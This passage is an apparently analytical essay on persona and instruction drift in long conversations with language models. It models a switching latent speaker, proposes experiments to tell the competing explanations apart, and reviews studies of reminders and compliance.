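The effect varied by model and task. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematical word problems and Claude 3.5 lost 6, while a Gemini model gained 6. On multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.5 lost 68 points. Most of the models date from 2024.

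This kind of impairment should affect any demanding task, including following an instruction. It doesn't by itself explain why a model would take on one character instead of another, but it could still contribute to measured drift, perhaps including Claude Sonnet 5's lower score after nonsense Latin.

### A speaker who may change

An inference account can also explain recency if the latent variable is a switching latent, which may change in the course of a text. Suppose there are two possible characters, the Assistant and a more personal speaker, and that each gives way to the other with probability h between turns. If p is the probability of the Assistant after one turn, its probability just before the next turn is

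$$p' = (1-h)\,p + h\,(1-p)$$

This is at most 1 − h, so the odds carried into the next turn are at most (1 − h)/h. If h is 1%, those odds cannot exceed 99 to 1, however long the history.

In the next table, the odds start even and each turn favours the Assistant by 3 to 1. The last two columns show how many turns of equally strong opposite evidence would be needed to bring the odds back to even or below.

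| Turns so far | Odds, fixed latent | Odds carried forward, switching latent | Opposing turns needed, fixed | Opposing turns needed, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 243 | 52 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 66 | 100 | 4 |

Suppose that after 100 turns the user sends a message that is 1,000 times more probable if the personal speaker is present. This message makes almost no difference to a reader with a fixed latent, but a reader with a switching latent goes from odds of 66 to 1 in favour of the Assistant to about 15 to 1 against.

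This version predicts that the change levels off within a few turns and is as easy to reverse late in a session as early on. With a larger h, behaviour depends almost entirely on the latest message. If h is 20% per turn, the odds carried forward can't exceed 4 to 1.

Neutral text, which both characters are equally likely to write, also changes p. In the symmetric example, the gap between p and one half shrinks by 2% per neutral turn and halves in about 34 turns. If the other character instead replaced the Assistant with probability 1% per turn, and the Assistant returned with probability 9%, neutral text would move the Assistant's probability towards 90%. A few routine exchanges could then partly reverse drift without mentioning the Assistant.

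Because of the ceiling, a hundred well-behaved turns in this example make the Assistant hardly more secure than seven do. A long record of good behaviour would therefore offer little protection against one highly unusual message.

A predictor has good reason to expect changes of speaker, because its training text includes novels that move between characters and web pages where readers' comments follow an article. The switching rate might be much lower in chat transcripts, which label every reply as the same assistant's.

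### Can this account fit any curve?

A critic could object that no result would now count against the inference account, because a researcher can choose the starting log odds, the evidence per turn, a discount exponent and a switching rate. For example, the researcher can explain behaviour that keeps changing with a low switching rate and behaviour that levels off with a high one. With only a few measured points, four adjustable parameters can fit most smooth curves.

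Descriptions without any inference have the same weakness. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers in simulated conversations with a service agent. They measured how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and history. The divergence levelled off, which the researchers attribute to a restoring force. Their evidence is a regression of the change in divergence on its current value D:

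$$\Delta D = a + bD$$

A negative b means that high values of D tend to fall, which can happen without a restoring force. If D varied randomly around a constant level, with no connection between turns, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the regression would give b = −1.

Defenders of the inference account can reply that it should be tested by estimating its parameters from the early part of a session and using them to predict the later part, rather than by how well it fits. The switching rate also sets the ceiling, the speed of recovery and the effect of neutral text, so one value has to account for all of them.

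A session in which all the evidence points the same way would hardly distinguish a fixed latent from a switching one. After three supporting turns in the example, the probability of the Assistant is 96.4% with a fixed latent and 95.1% with a switching one, and after ten turns both are above 98%. After ten supporting turns and four opposing ones, though, the probability is 99.9% with a fixed latent and 38% with a switching one.

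A fair test would therefore reverse the evidence early, say at turn 20, estimate the parameters from the recovery, and predict the recovery from another reversal at turn 200. With a switching latent, the second recovery should take about as many turns as the first. With a discount exponent of 0.5, the accumulated evidence would be about three times as large at turn 200 as at turn 20, so recovery should take longer if the opposing turns keep their full strength. Arora and colleagues' successful forecasts don't settle which account is right, because their examples all supported the same task.

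### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can also change the context directly and see what happens to the answer to a fixed question.

| Explanation | Reorder the earlier messages | Insert neutral text | Repeat the instruction before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attention | Matters if attention favours recent tokens | Weakens the instruction as tokens are added | Compliance recovers |
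| Impairment from length | No effect | Performance falls on many tasks | Little effect |
| Fixed latent | No effect if messages are independent evidence | No effect | Small effect, the same wherever the copy goes |
| Switching latent | The latest messages count most | Belief returns to its long-run average | Larger effect, which fades over later turns |

Ding and colleagues found that shuffling a coding session made little difference. A fixed latent predicts this, but so does a switching one if the text is of much the same kind throughout. A more revealing test would compare the two possible orders of a block of personal conversation and a block of technical work.

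Researchers could use neutral text to test whether an early instruction loses influence because of attention or because a latent variable switches. They could insert the same number of tokens as either one long file or fifty short exchanges. If attention is the cause and only the number of tokens matters, both should weaken the instruction equally. If switching is the cause, the fifty exchanges should weaken it more, because a change of speaker is more likely between turns than within a file.

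Li and colleagues' measurements in Llama 2 7B fit the second pattern better, because attention to the system prompt dropped between replies but not within them. The measurements also suggest that the two explanations may be compatible, since reduced attention to old turns could be how a network discounts evidence about a speaker who may have changed.

Repeating an instruction does help. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed an instruction 26% of the time when it appeared only in a tool's description and 65% of the time when it was repeated. But the instruction's content explained four times as much of the variance as its position did.

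*Instruction Capacity* describes a further result from SEQUOR, a set of 50-turn dialogues. When a rule was replaced midway, compliance returned to its initial level and then fell faster than before. Equal sharing of attention predicts neither change, because a new rule that arrives after 10,000 tokens would start with a small share, which would then decline slowly. A constant switching rate explains the recovery but not the faster fall. Perhaps compliance falls faster because the old rule is still in the context and competes with the new one.

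### Reminders and restarts

Leins, Haase and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on reminders, reported in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). They told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B to play a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who describes a school day to a friend. This tests an assigned character, not the Assistant persona. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's.

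After every four turns, the same four models rated 18 symptoms using only the latest exchange, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the model received either a two-sentence reminder to follow its persona or the full description again. These reminders came either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved far enough from its first value. In the remaining condition, another model compared recent behaviour with the initial ratings and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had changed.

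| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, triggered by drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, triggered by drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, triggered by drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

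Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, so impairment from the length of the context can't be the only cause. Reminding the model only after it drifted was not clearly better than reminding it on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than giving a short reminder, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for either symptom level separately.

The tailored instruction worked far better, which fits Zhu and Yuan's finding that models often remember a rule without applying it. But the researchers scored the conversations on the same 18 symptoms that the instruction was designed to correct. The model that wrote the instruction was also shown the recent conversation, so the instruction's success may not be due to its wording alone.

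The software removed each reminder from the context after the student's next reply, so any lasting benefit had to come through that reply. If a model treated its own replies as lasting evidence of a fixed character, a few more replies in character should have kept later ones in character too.

An additional set of runs, in which the model received five reminders instead of three, suggests that little of the benefit lasted. At the sixth rating, only the five-reminder runs had just received a reminder, and they scored higher by 3.4 points with the short reminder and 4.6 with the full description. At the last rating, both sets had just received one, and the differences were only 1.3 and 0.3 points. A recent reminder evidently mattered more than the number of earlier ones, though the comparison is rough because the researchers generated the two sets separately.

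Both diluted attention and a switching latent predict such a short-lived effect. But part of the decline may occur because a student who has already described losing homework and interrupting a teacher has fewer symptoms left to mention. Without reminders, the score fell steeply at first and then by about 2.4 points per rating. A logarithmic curve fit this decline almost as well as the researchers' two-part line, and the score was still falling at turn 28, so the data don't show whether it would have levelled off, as a switching latent predicts.

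Restarting the model with only the original instruction in its context removes old evidence, competition for attention and excess length together. If a restart restores the instruction's influence, that alone would not show which of the three had weakened it. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, would not separate them cleanly either, because the summary may preserve evidence about the speaker.

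Researchers could learn more by asking the same question after three contexts that all end with the instruction. The first begins with the old conversation, the second contains only the instruction, and the third begins with neutral text as long as the old conversation. The second and third differ only in length. The first and third should give the same answers if only the number of tokens matters, and different answers if the old conversation still counts as evidence. With a fixed latent, that difference should grow as the old conversation gets longer, whereas with a switching latent it should soon level off.
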